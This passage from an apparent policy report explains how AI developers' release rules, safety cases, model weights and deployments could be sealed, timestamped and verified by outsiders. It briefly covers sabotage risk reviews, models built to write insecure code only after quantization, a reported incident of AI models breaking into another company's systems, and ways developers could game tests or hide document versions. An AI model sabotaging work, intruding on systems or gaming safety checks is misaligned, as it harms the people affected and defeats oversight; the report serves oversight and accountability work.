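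Only evidence from outside the record can rule this out. An independent evaluator can confirm when it first had access to the model, and the company's computer logs may show earlier tests. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they tell the Attorney General that the company has broken the law, for example by making a misleading statement about how it followed its framework.

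### An amendment on day 15

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a rule during a test. Suppose that by day 15 the testers have marked 500 tasks and the model has completed 115 of them, so it is on course for about 230 and would fail. Staff then discover that the marking program accepts wrong answers on 60 of the 1,000 tasks. They can't edit the sealed rule, so they write a second record:

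| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, replacing version 1.0, whose hash is c1 |
| Date | 16 March 2027 |
| Change | Leave out the 60 tasks listed below. No release if the model completes more than 188 of the other 940, which is still 20 per cent. |
| Reason | The marking program accepts wrong answers on these tasks |
| Results already known | 115 of the first 500 tasks completed |
| Approved by | The head of safety, by name |

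The line about known results matters most because it shows that staff made the change when the model was heading for failure. The developer seals this record, timestamps it and logs it under the same subject as the first. Anyone watching the log can see that day that the company changed its rule mid-test, and can ask why before the release.

When the tests end, the model has completed 225 tasks, including 50 of the faulty ones. It fails version 1.0 with 225 against a limit of 200, and passes version 1.1 with 175 against a limit of 188. The release therefore depends on the amendment. On day 90 the company opens both versions, and an expert with access to the 60 tasks can check whether the marking program was wrong.

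If staff had simply raised the limit to 250, the log entry would have looked the same until day 90. The company should therefore publish its reason for an amendment the same day, even if the numbers stay sealed. It could also promise not to release under a looser rule until an outside evaluator has confirmed the reason. SB 53 is less demanding, since the company would have until day 45, fifteen days after the release, to publish this change even if it counted as a material modification of the company's framework.

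### Publishing the promise instead

The example shows a serious weakness in sealing. If the model had completed 250 tasks and the company had released it anyway, the public would have found out 60 days later, when millions of people might already have used it. If the company had let people download the weights, it couldn't have taken them back.

Outsiders can check a company against a published promise immediately. Critics could object to Grok Code Fast 1 because both xAI's limit and the model's score were public, and they could question Google about Deep Think because they could read the sentence on material increases. If those companies had sealed their rules, nobody outside could have raised either problem until the companies unsealed them. Publishing also lets people criticise a rule before anyone relies on it. xAI's limit deserved some criticism because it allowed a model to lie almost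 half the time.

A company doesn't need to seal a promise to fix its date. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps dated copies of public web pages, and a company can't edit those copies. A company can also timestamp the page it publishes, so that proof of the date doesn't depend on an archive having copied the page that week.

Developers should publish their commitments by default and should have to justify each part they seal. A company can amend or abandon a sealed promise as easily as a public one, and fewer people can argue for keeping it. Public promises can still fail, as Anthropic's pause commitment did.

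The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Companies should still share such details with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives the example of security, where a company could state publicly that its protection meets its commitments, and tell the government exactly what level of protection it has and how it achieves it.

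Telling a regulator the rule on day 0 is better than sealing it from everyone, because the regulator can object on day 30. Publishing a hash as well lets everyone else confirm later that they and the regulator saw the same rule.

| Part of the commitment | Publish or seal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, hazard, dates and who decides | Publish | Outsiders need these to notice a breach |
| Exceptions and the procedure for changes | Publish | Most of the disputes above began here |
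| Threshold and scoring method | Usually publish | An attacker gains little from them |
| Safeguards | Publish the required standard, seal the details | Details of a filter can help people get round it |
| Test tasks | Seal until the test is retired | They may describe dangerous methods, and anyone who knows them can prepare for the test |

Whether to keep the threshold secret is a borderline case. The company in the example wanted to hide it from attackers, but attackers can learn more by trying the model, and companies often publish their scores anyway. The strongest reason for secrecy is that the threshold might reveal which steps in making a weapon the company considers decisive. The company could keep those steps in the sealed tasks and publish the threshold of 200.

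Belfield acknowledges that expected release dates are also commercially sensitive, since competitors could change their plans in response. That may justify sealing a date for a few weeks, but it doesn't justify hiding the safety rule that goes with it.

Sealing the test tasks helps only if the developer doesn't know them. A developer that writes and seals its own tasks could train the model to fail those 1,000 while leaving its dangerous abilities intact. An outside evaluator should therefore write the tasks, seal them on day 0 and give the developer only the hash. After the test, the evaluator can show the tasks to an auditor, who can check them against the hash to confirm that the evaluator didn't replace hard tasks with easy ones.

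## Keeping the versions of a safety case

Unlike a release rule, which fits on a page and may never change, a safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and staff rewrite it whenever the evidence changes. If the model later does harm, an investigator will want to know which version the people who approved the release had in front of them. The developer's own files can't prove this, because the developer can edit them.

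### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example for a model that anyone can use.

| Part | In the sketch | What would call for a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (they call it the objective) | Less than a one in ten million chance a year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 people or more | The company adopts a stricter limit |
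| Argument | The model stays below a set of red lines for dangerous abilities, so it couldn't cause such harm even if it tried | Someone finds a route to harm that the red lines miss |
| Evidence | Test results with the scoring script, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of later improvements | A new result, or an error in an old one |
| Scope and assumptions | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and another AI flags suspicious use to staff | A new snapshot of the model, different safeguards or wider access |

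The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the decision-makers read it. All of them are supposed to assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

The sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training that uses up to 10 per cent of the computing used to pre-train the model. Pre-training the model in the sketch took 10^26 operations, so its developer would need a new case after roughly 10^25 operations of further training.

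A case can go out of date much faster than that. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. Anyone judging a decision OpenAI's managers made on 25 August would need the assessment as it stood that day. Incidents can undermine a case just as quickly. The August statement cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

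Critics say safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. Keeping the versions lets critics examine the argument the company relied on, though it doesn't resolve their objections.

### Freezing a version

Staff can't usefully hash a document they are still editing, so someone has to declare a freeze that covers both the text and the evidence. If the case links to a live dashboard of test results, a reader in 2030 will see whatever it shows then, so staff should save the results, the scoring script and the transcripts as files.

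The developer then writes a one-page cover sheet in plain text:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Safety case for cyberattacks, model A, public release |
| Version and date | 3, 29 March 2027 |
| Previous version | c2, the sealed commitment to version 2 |
| Text | One hash that fixes the full text |
| Evidence | The hash of a list of 212 files, which gives the hash of each |
| Model | An identifier calculated from the model's files |
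| Changes | What staff changed since version 2, and why |
| Decision | Release committee, 30 March 2027 |

The developer seals the sheet as c3 with a new blinding value, r3, as it did with the release rule, and gives the list of evidence files its own blinding value.

The authors and the reviewer sign c3, and the committee members sign it to confirm that this is the version they received. Before the committee meets, the developer gets timestamp tokens on the signed file and enters c3 in a public log. The minutes should then record c3 next to the decision. The committee need not adjourn for a spelling mistake, but if a member spots a wrong score during the meeting, it should adjourn until staff have sealed version 4.

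### Three versions with one missing

Model A needs a filter that blocks at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Version 1 of the safety case reports that it blocks 994. Outside testers then rewrite each request as a series of harmless-looking questions, and the filter blocks only 941, so version 2 concludes that the model isn't safe to release. Engineers retrain the filter, which now blocks 992 of the rewritten requests. Version 3 concludes that the model is safe, and the company releases it on 31 March.

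| Version | Date | Requests blocked | Conclusion | Previous version | Its own commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 March | 994 | Safe | None | 4d1a… |
| 2 | 25 March | 941 | Not safe | 4d1a… | 9be7… |
| 3 | 29 March | 992 | Safe | 9be7… | 07c2… |

In June, criminals use the model to attack a hospital. An investigator asks for every version of the safety case. The company has deleted version 2 and hands over only versions 1 and 3. The investigator recomputes the commitment to version 1 and gets 4d1a…, but the cover sheet of version 3 lists the previous version's commitment as 9be7…, so the investigator knows that a version is missing.

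The company could edit version 3 to point to 4d1a… and label it version 2, but the edited sheet would have a different commitment, which would match neither the timestamp tokens of 29 March nor the committee's signatures. The company could also try to write a harmless replacement for version 2, but nothing it wrote would produce 9be7…. If it claimed to have lost version 2, the rule that failure to open counts as a breach should apply.

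The missing version matters because the engineers may have retrained the filter on the same 1,000 rewritten requests that they then used to test it. If so, the score of 992 shows that the filter has learned those requests, but it is little evidence of how the filter would handle new ones. Someone who read only versions 1 and 3 would see two good scores and have no reason to ask about retraining.

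### What the chain can't detect

The chain is worthless as evidence if the developer keeps it to itself, because the developer could delete version 2 in June, relink the others and collect new signatures from cooperative staff. Dates recorded by outside parties prevent this.

Even in a lodged chain, the last version has no link to anything written after it. If testers had got the filter down to 905 on the morning of the release and staff had written a version 4, the company could delete it, and versions 1 to 3 would still pass every check. The log would contain an unexplained fourth entry only if staff had lodged version 4, and it would have no record of a result they had left in a chat message.

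A developer can also keep parallel chains. After version 1, one team could write a version 2 concluding that the model is safe, and another could write one concluding that it is dangerous. Both contain 4d1a… and both verify, so the company can present whichever suits it. Outsiders see two sealed entries in the log but can't tell that both follow version 1, because the link is inside the sealed sheet.

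The developer can fix this by writing the version number and the previous commitment openly in the log entry. This reveals how often staff revise the case, but nothing about its contents. The log's operator could then refuse a second successor to version 1. A developer could still keep a second chain in a different log or under a different subject name, so the investigator should also ask staff under oath whether other versions existed.

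Signatures on the right version of a safety case don't prove that anybody understood it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE Systems, which had prepared much of the aircraft's safety case, had left over 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and over 30 per cent "unclassified". When BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as finished, it didn't say how many remained. A sealed copy of the safety case would have been genuine, but it wouldn't have shown what the customer was told at that meeting. Committees often decide from slides and a spoken summary, so the developer should also seal the slides and keep proper minutes.

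### Tying the public version to the full one

Developers usually publish a safety case with some passages blacked out. A reader then has to trust that the rest is the text the committee saw. A hash of the full file doesn't help, because the reader would need the full file to check it.

The hash tree that seals many records under one value can also seal many paragraphs. Suppose the company wants to hide five of the full text's 400 paragraphs. Before the committee meets, the company seals each paragraph with its own blinding value, combines the 400 commitments into a tree and writes the root on the cover sheet. Later it publishes the cover sheet with r3, the 395 open paragraphs with their blinding values, and only the sealed commitments for the other five. A reader rebuilds the tree, compares the root with the one on the cover sheet, recomputes c3 and looks it up in the log. This adds only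 32 bytes per paragraph to the publication, or 12,800 bytes in total.

If the root matches, the 395 paragraphs are word for word what the company sealed, and the reader knows where the five gaps are. The company has to cap paragraph length in advance, or it could hide a whole chapter in one gap.

The method works for deletions but not for rewording. If the company publishes a summary, readers cannot check it against the full text by calculation and have to rely on someone who has read both.

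### What reviewers with the full text have added

METR has done this several times for Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered the same question for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the review, METR's staff saw the five redacted passages and a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one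 redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. It also said it was more confident because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore can't have informed the original decision to release the model.

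METR downgraded one objection from significant to minor partly because of evidence that was in neither the public report nor the full one. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated check for bad incentives in its training environments had failed to run on 4 per cent of them, and that staff had looked through those by hand. An investigator who obtained the full report years later wouldn't find this exchange, so a developer should add such answers to the evidence files and seal a new version.

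The reviews also show how easily a report can end up in several versions. METR (2026) published reviews of two texts, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public report to match the later one "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording". It promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinion. Its announcement identifies the texts by date but gives no hashes, so an outsider can't establish whether a copy that surfaces later is one that METR read. In May, METR again published an original and an updated review, this time of a section on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research.

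METR could close most of this gap by adding one line to each review that gives the commitment to the text it had read. That line would also date the text independently of Anthropic.

OpenAI has recently given outside reviewers more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

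Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. An attestation is worth timestamping because it is a short statement that OpenAI might later regret.

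### Model reports under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act, comes closest to giving an outside body every version. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must write a Model Report before it puts one of the most advanced models on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

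The company must update the report when it has reason to think the justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, new tools for the model or a better testing method. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before customers get the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities haven't changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

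A company gives the EU's AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. It sends updates within five business days of approving them internally. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Companies must keep their documentation on the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the launch, and publish a summary of the report where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

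None of the ten commitments in the chapter asks for an outside timestamp or a hash. Regular delivery to the AI Office serves much of the same purpose, since the Office can note when a report arrived. But a company may provide access through a link it controls, and it could later change the file. The five days allowed for delivery also give staff time to alter the text after the company's managers have approved it. The AI Office could remove both problems by saving its own copy and asking for a hash of the report on the day of approval.

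The documentation rule is similarly weak because it requires companies to keep the information up to date and retain it, but doesn't expressly require them to retain each superseded version. The American state laws on safety frameworks don't require a dated record outside the company either.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

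In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into the stages of research, use by the company's staff, and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

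This arrangement should produce at least two versions of any safety case. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so an argument based on isolation no longer holds. Before release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during staff use, which are new evidence.

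日本時事新聞 mentions outside testing for the most capable models, but not a dated record held by anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI could add one by lodging a commitment with an outside party before each review, without publishing any of the safety case.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices

The operator of an American nuclear power plant files a safety analysis report with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must file updates at least every 24 months. It may make some changes to the plant without asking first, but it must record why each one didn't need approval. Since the Commission has its own copy of every report it received, the operator can't quietly replace an old one.

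Medical device makers mostly keep the versions of their documents themselves. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires companies to review and approve changes to controlled documents and to keep at least one copy of obsolete ones for a set period. Inspectors can ask to see these documents, much as an investigator can ask an AI developer for its files.

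The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can hold a genuine document and still be misled. The aircraft had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing originally stated in its safety assessment that MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at lower speeds. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the assessment Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still contained the old figure. In 2020 the US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they didn't. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

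A timestamp or hash of Boeing's assessment would have been valid, but the FAA's engineers needed a link between the document and the aircraft as it would fly. For an AI system, the model line on the cover sheet provides that link only if someone checks it. On the day of release, a person outside the product team should compare the identifier on the approved sheet with that of the model about to go live, and stop the release if they differ.

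### What clinical trials show about fixing plans in advance

Medicine has the best evidence on whether lodging a plan with an outsider changes behaviour. A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and researchers can make a useless drug look good by presenting whichever outcome came out well as the main one. An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared 102 Danish trials with the protocols that ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62 per cent of them, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the one by which a trial is supposed to be judged. Of 49 researchers who answered a survey, 42 denied leaving any outcomes unreported, despite clear evidence that they had.

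From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials whose researchers hadn't registered them in advance. The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and publishes the dated history of every entry. Researchers can still change a registered outcome, but anyone can see when they did. The register works without a hash chain because someone other than the researchers keeps the versions.

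Registration hasn't stopped researchers from switching outcomes. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials published in 2008 and found that researchers had adequately registered only 147 of them before the trial ended. In 46 of those 147 (31 per cent), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The team could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. The fall from 62 to 31 per cent is encouraging, but part of it may come from differences between the studies, which covered different kinds of trial. A protocol also contains more detail that a paper can contradict than a register entry does.

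Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a much larger difference in 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because standard treatment also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But a drop this large is hard to explain without registration.

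The register doesn't check papers against plans, and the journals that required registration often haven't either. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials published in five leading journals over six weeks and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. They sent a letter for each, and the journals published 23 of the letters after a median delay of 99 days.

Goldacre's team could make this comparison because the plans were public. Only a reviewer with access to the full text can do the same for a sealed safety case, so when the developer lodges the first version, it should name that reviewer and the date by which they will report.

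## Fixing which model weights were tested and deployed

The cover sheet of a safety case identifies the model by a short identifier, which the developer calculates by hashing the weight manifest, a list of the model's files with their hashes. Two people who calculate the same identifier have the same weights, whatever name the company sells them under.

### Making a weight manifest

Suppose model A consists of 400 files of weights, 5 gigabytes each, and a few small files, such as the settings that describe its layers. The weights come to 2 terabytes. The developer copies everything into a folder that staff can't change, lists the files in alphabetical order, cuts each large file into chunks of 1 gigabyte and hashes every chunk. The result is a plain text list:

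| File | Chunk | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| layers-001 | 1 of 5 | 8c41… |
| layers-001 | 2 of 5 | e09b… |
| … | … | … |
| layers-400 | 5 of 5 | 27fa… |
| settings | Whole file | b316… |

With about 2,000 lines of 100 bytes, the list takes up roughly 200 kilobytes. The developer hashes it to get the identifier

w = H(list)

and then signs w, gets timestamp tokens on the signed file and enters it in a public log, as it did with its release rule. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends much the same procedure for very large models.

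A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, to hash a 2-terabyte model. If the developer hashes chunks of the model in parallel, eight streams finish in 125 seconds and a hundred in 10, but only if the disks can supply the data that fast. A single fast drive reads perhaps 10 gigabytes a second, so a model stored on one drive takes at least 200 seconds. Even so, the check is quick enough to repeat every time a server loads the model.

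Chunks also help locate a fault. If one chunk in 2,000 fails to match, a damaged disk is the likely cause. If all of them fail, the files belong to another model or a converted copy. The developer has to record the chunk size, because the same weights cut into chunks of another size, such as 2 gigabytes, give a different w.

The list also has to cover every file in the folder. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the manual for a free signing program, shows how a signer can leave out a README file. That omission is harmless, but an attacker could add an unlisted file in an older model format, such as Python's pickle, that can run hidden code when a program opens it. Whoever checks the model should reject any folder that contains an unlisted file.

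Nobody can guess 2 terabytes of weights, so w is safe to publish without a blinding value. Publishing the list would reveal roughly how many weights the model has, because it shows the number and size of the files. Publishing w also helps a thief slightly, since someone who has stolen the weights could recompute w to convince a buyer that the copy is genuine. A blinding value on the first line of the list prevents this, but then only people who know the blinding value can check the model.

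### Signing weights for publication

Companies that publish weights for anyone to download already sign them in a similar way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher makes one signature file, separate from the model, that lists every model file with its hash and contains a signature over the whole list. Publishers therefore don't need to repackage the model or adapt the signature to each file format. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

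If a publisher signs models with an ordinary long-lived key, anyone who steals the key can sign tampered models with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of a person or an automated process. The signing program records the certificate and the signature in a public transparency log. The publisher can watch the log for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name, and users can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

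The Coalition for Secure AI wants a signature as soon as training ends and another at publication, because an insider could alter the files in between. It also wants a new signature whenever somebody fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) or converts it. A developer that keeps its weights private can follow the same timetable. If w is the same after training, at the start of the safety tests and on the day of release, nobody has changed the files in between. If w differs, staff should have a signed record of what they changed.

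Publishers can add signed claims to the manifest, such as a test score. The signature identifies who made the claim but, like a timestamp, doesn't show that the claim is true.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Comparing hashes can lead an outsider to think, wrongly, that a company has swapped its model. Developers usually test a model with 16 bits for each weight, and may then serve it with 8 to save memory. The conversion shrinks model A from 2 terabytes to 1 and changes every chunk, so the identifier w is completely different, though the model's answers normally change very little.

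The developer can avoid this by recording both identifiers and the exact conversion program. An auditor can then run the program on the tested files and check that it produces the deployed ones. The auditor should still repeat some of the safety tests, because conversion can make a model less safe. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built models that wrote secure code at full precision and much less secure code after a user converted them to lower precision.

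A match can also be falsely reassuring, because a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. On 8 July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code around the bot, which had been active for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. If so, a weight manifest would have matched before, during and after the episode. In August and September 2025, bugs that didn't involve new weights made the answers of Anthropic's Claude worse. The bugs were in the systems that run the model, and one of them put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

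Safety filters are usually separate programs, so w stays the same if staff switch off the filter that blocked 992 of 1,000 dangerous requests in the earlier safety case. Tools matter just as much, because a model that can only chat may be unable to attack a computer network but may succeed, with the same weights, if it is given a command line and an internet connection.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weight files unchanged. Developers often store the result as an adapter, a small extra file that the server combines with the original weights as the model runs. An adapter for a 2-terabyte model might be a few gigabytes. An auditor who hashed only the original files would find a match even if the adapter had removed much of the model's safety training.

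### What a deployment record must add

The hash that the release committee approves should therefore cover everything that shapes the model's behaviour. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes that developers commit all checkpoints (saved versions of a model), along with the surrounding software and everything else used to run them, to at least one independent governing body, without revealing any of it.

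| Item | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | w for the tested and the deployed files, and the conversion program | A converted copy looks like a different model |
| Adapters | The hash of each, or "none" | Fine-tuning goes unnoticed |
| System prompt | The full text, sealed | Staff change the model's instructions overnight |
| Filters | A manifest for each filter and the score at which it blocks a request | Staff loosen the filter to reduce complaints |
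| Tools | What the model can reach, and with what permissions | A chat model becomes an agent |
| Serving software | The hash of the program and its settings | A bug or a new setting changes the answers |
| Routing | Which versions run under this name, and for what share of users | Most users get a model that nobody tested |
| Dates | When this combination started and stopped | Nobody can tell which version a victim used |

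The developer seals each item with its own blinding value, combines the sealed values in a hash tree and lodges the root, d. The safety case should then use d, not just w, to identify the system it covers.

System prompts can change every week, so the developer will produce many records. Lodging them takes little work, since one root a day can cover them all, but the release committee can't meet to review every minor edit. The developer should decide in advance which changes need new safety tests and which need only a new record. A new adapter or a looser filter clearly needs new tests, while a corrected date in the system prompt needs only a new record.

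### Showing what a server has loaded

A deployment record is only the developer's statement about its own servers. To check it, a user needs evidence from the machine that answers their queries. One source is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and isolates a program even from the machine's owner.

To check the weights, the user's device sends the server a random number. As the server's program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the program, called a measurement. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds this hash, w, to the report. The chip signs the measurement, w and the random number with a key the manufacturer built into it. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares w with the value in the public log. The random number prevents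 reuse of an old report, as the nonce does in a timestamp request.

AI models run mostly on specialised chips, which have to be inside the protected area too. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference considers either building protection into the AI chip or connecting the chip to a protected area on an ordinary processor.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on checking claims about AI systems, describes several limits. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the way it manages its keys. The protection is weak against sophisticated physical attacks. Current versions usually don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Physical attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the developer is the party under suspicion and may own the building where the chips are. If its engineers extracted a signing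 key, they could sign a report with any w they liked, and a user would see a valid signature.

An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, is more hopeful and argues that confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips is probably enough to start verifying claims about AI. Both views can be right, because the technology is good enough to catch a careless company that deployed the wrong files and would make it expensive for a determined one to lie.

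### Public logs of server software

The report's measurement of the server's program is only a hash, so the user still needs to know that the program behind it hashes the weights and doesn't copy the conversation elsewhere.

Apple addressed this in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple records the measurement of every software image it runs there in an append-only log, and promised to publish each image within 90 days. The phone sends its data only to servers whose reports match an entry in the log. Researchers can download and examine the images, so Apple could not use a deceptive program without publishing it. However, Apple runs the log itself.

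Meta gave that job to an outside company, Cloudflare, for the WhatsApp system described earlier. That log also covers language models and system prompts, so it is closer to a public deployment record than Apple's, though fewer people can inspect what is behind the entries. A developer could publish its server software as Apple does and record d in an outside log as Meta does with its hashes.

A log entry shows that a version was allowed to run, but not that it answered a particular question. A user who expects to need evidence later should keep the server's signed report along with the answer.

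### Proving that an answer came from the committed weights

Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that existing signing tools cover stored model files, but no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of such a system, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

The simplest method is to rerun recorded questions. An auditor loads the weights, checks w, feeds in a sample of the questions and compares the answers with those in the developer's records. But even an honest developer's server may not give the same answer twice. Computers round off numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 32-bit format that many AI chips use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives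 1. Chips that do thousands of additions at once don't always do them in the same order. Researchers have built prototypes that avoid this problem, but every part of the software has to support them, and an update to any part can bring the problem back.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show, without handing over the weights, that the model behind w gives this answer to this question. The proof is as strong as the cryptography, but producing it takes a great deal of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the computation typically needed at 1,000 or more times that of the original calculation. It cites a system that takes around 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with up to 13 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, model A has a trillion weights, about 77 times as many.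 If the time grows in proportion, each answer would take about 19 hours to prove. The gap between the time needed to prove an answer and the time needed to generate it has been closing quickly, and some researchers now expect that within some years proofs for the largest models will be produced as fast as the answers.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that takes much less computation. A neural network calculates its answer in layers, and each value in a layer is a weighted sum of values in the layer before, passed through a fixed function. The server commits to all of these values in a hash tree. The client picks one value in the last layer at random, and asks for it and the values that feed into it. The client checks the sum using the correct weights, then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check one layer earlier, until it reaches the original question.

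If the server used a very different model, the sums along the path should not add up. The method takes the server milliseconds instead of minutes. The team tested it on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Their attempts to forge a convincing set of values failed, but they haven't proved that forgery is impossible.

One check may miss a cheat, so an auditor can run many. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of catching a false answer, the chance that 100 independent checks would all miss the cheat would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

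The method is designed to detect models that behave substantially differently, which limits its use for safety. It would probably detect that a company had replaced model A with a small, cheap model, but it might miss fine-tuning that made model A answer one kind of dangerous question, because nearly everything else about the model would stay the same. Each check also reveals a few of the weights, so a developer with secret weights would need to add more cryptography.

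### Records of how the weights were made

A manifest dates the finished weights but doesn't show how the developer produced them. For example, if the developer claims that it left papers on virus engineering out of the training data, an auditor can't verify this from the weights, which are a list of numbers.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a record that the training program writes as it runs. Each time the program updates the weights on a batch of data, it adds an entry to a signed hash chain, containing a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the batch. Hashing all the weights at every update would take too long, so the program multiplies them by fixed vectors and uses the much smaller set of numbers that results as the fingerprint. To change the weights without changing the fingerprint, a trainer has to alter many of them at once.

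The program also replays randomly chosen updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded weights. If it replayed 1 per cent of updates and a trainer had inserted 500 false ones, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. It would miss a single false update 99 per cent of the time, so detecting one would depend on the fingerprints.

In a training run for a model with 2 billion weights, keeping the record increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. That overhead is low, but model A is 500 times larger, and Liu and Sharma have not tested a model close to that size. Their practical version also depends on a scrambled signing program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and they assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it. That is a strong assumption when the trainer is a company with excellent engineers and AI models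 that find security flaws.

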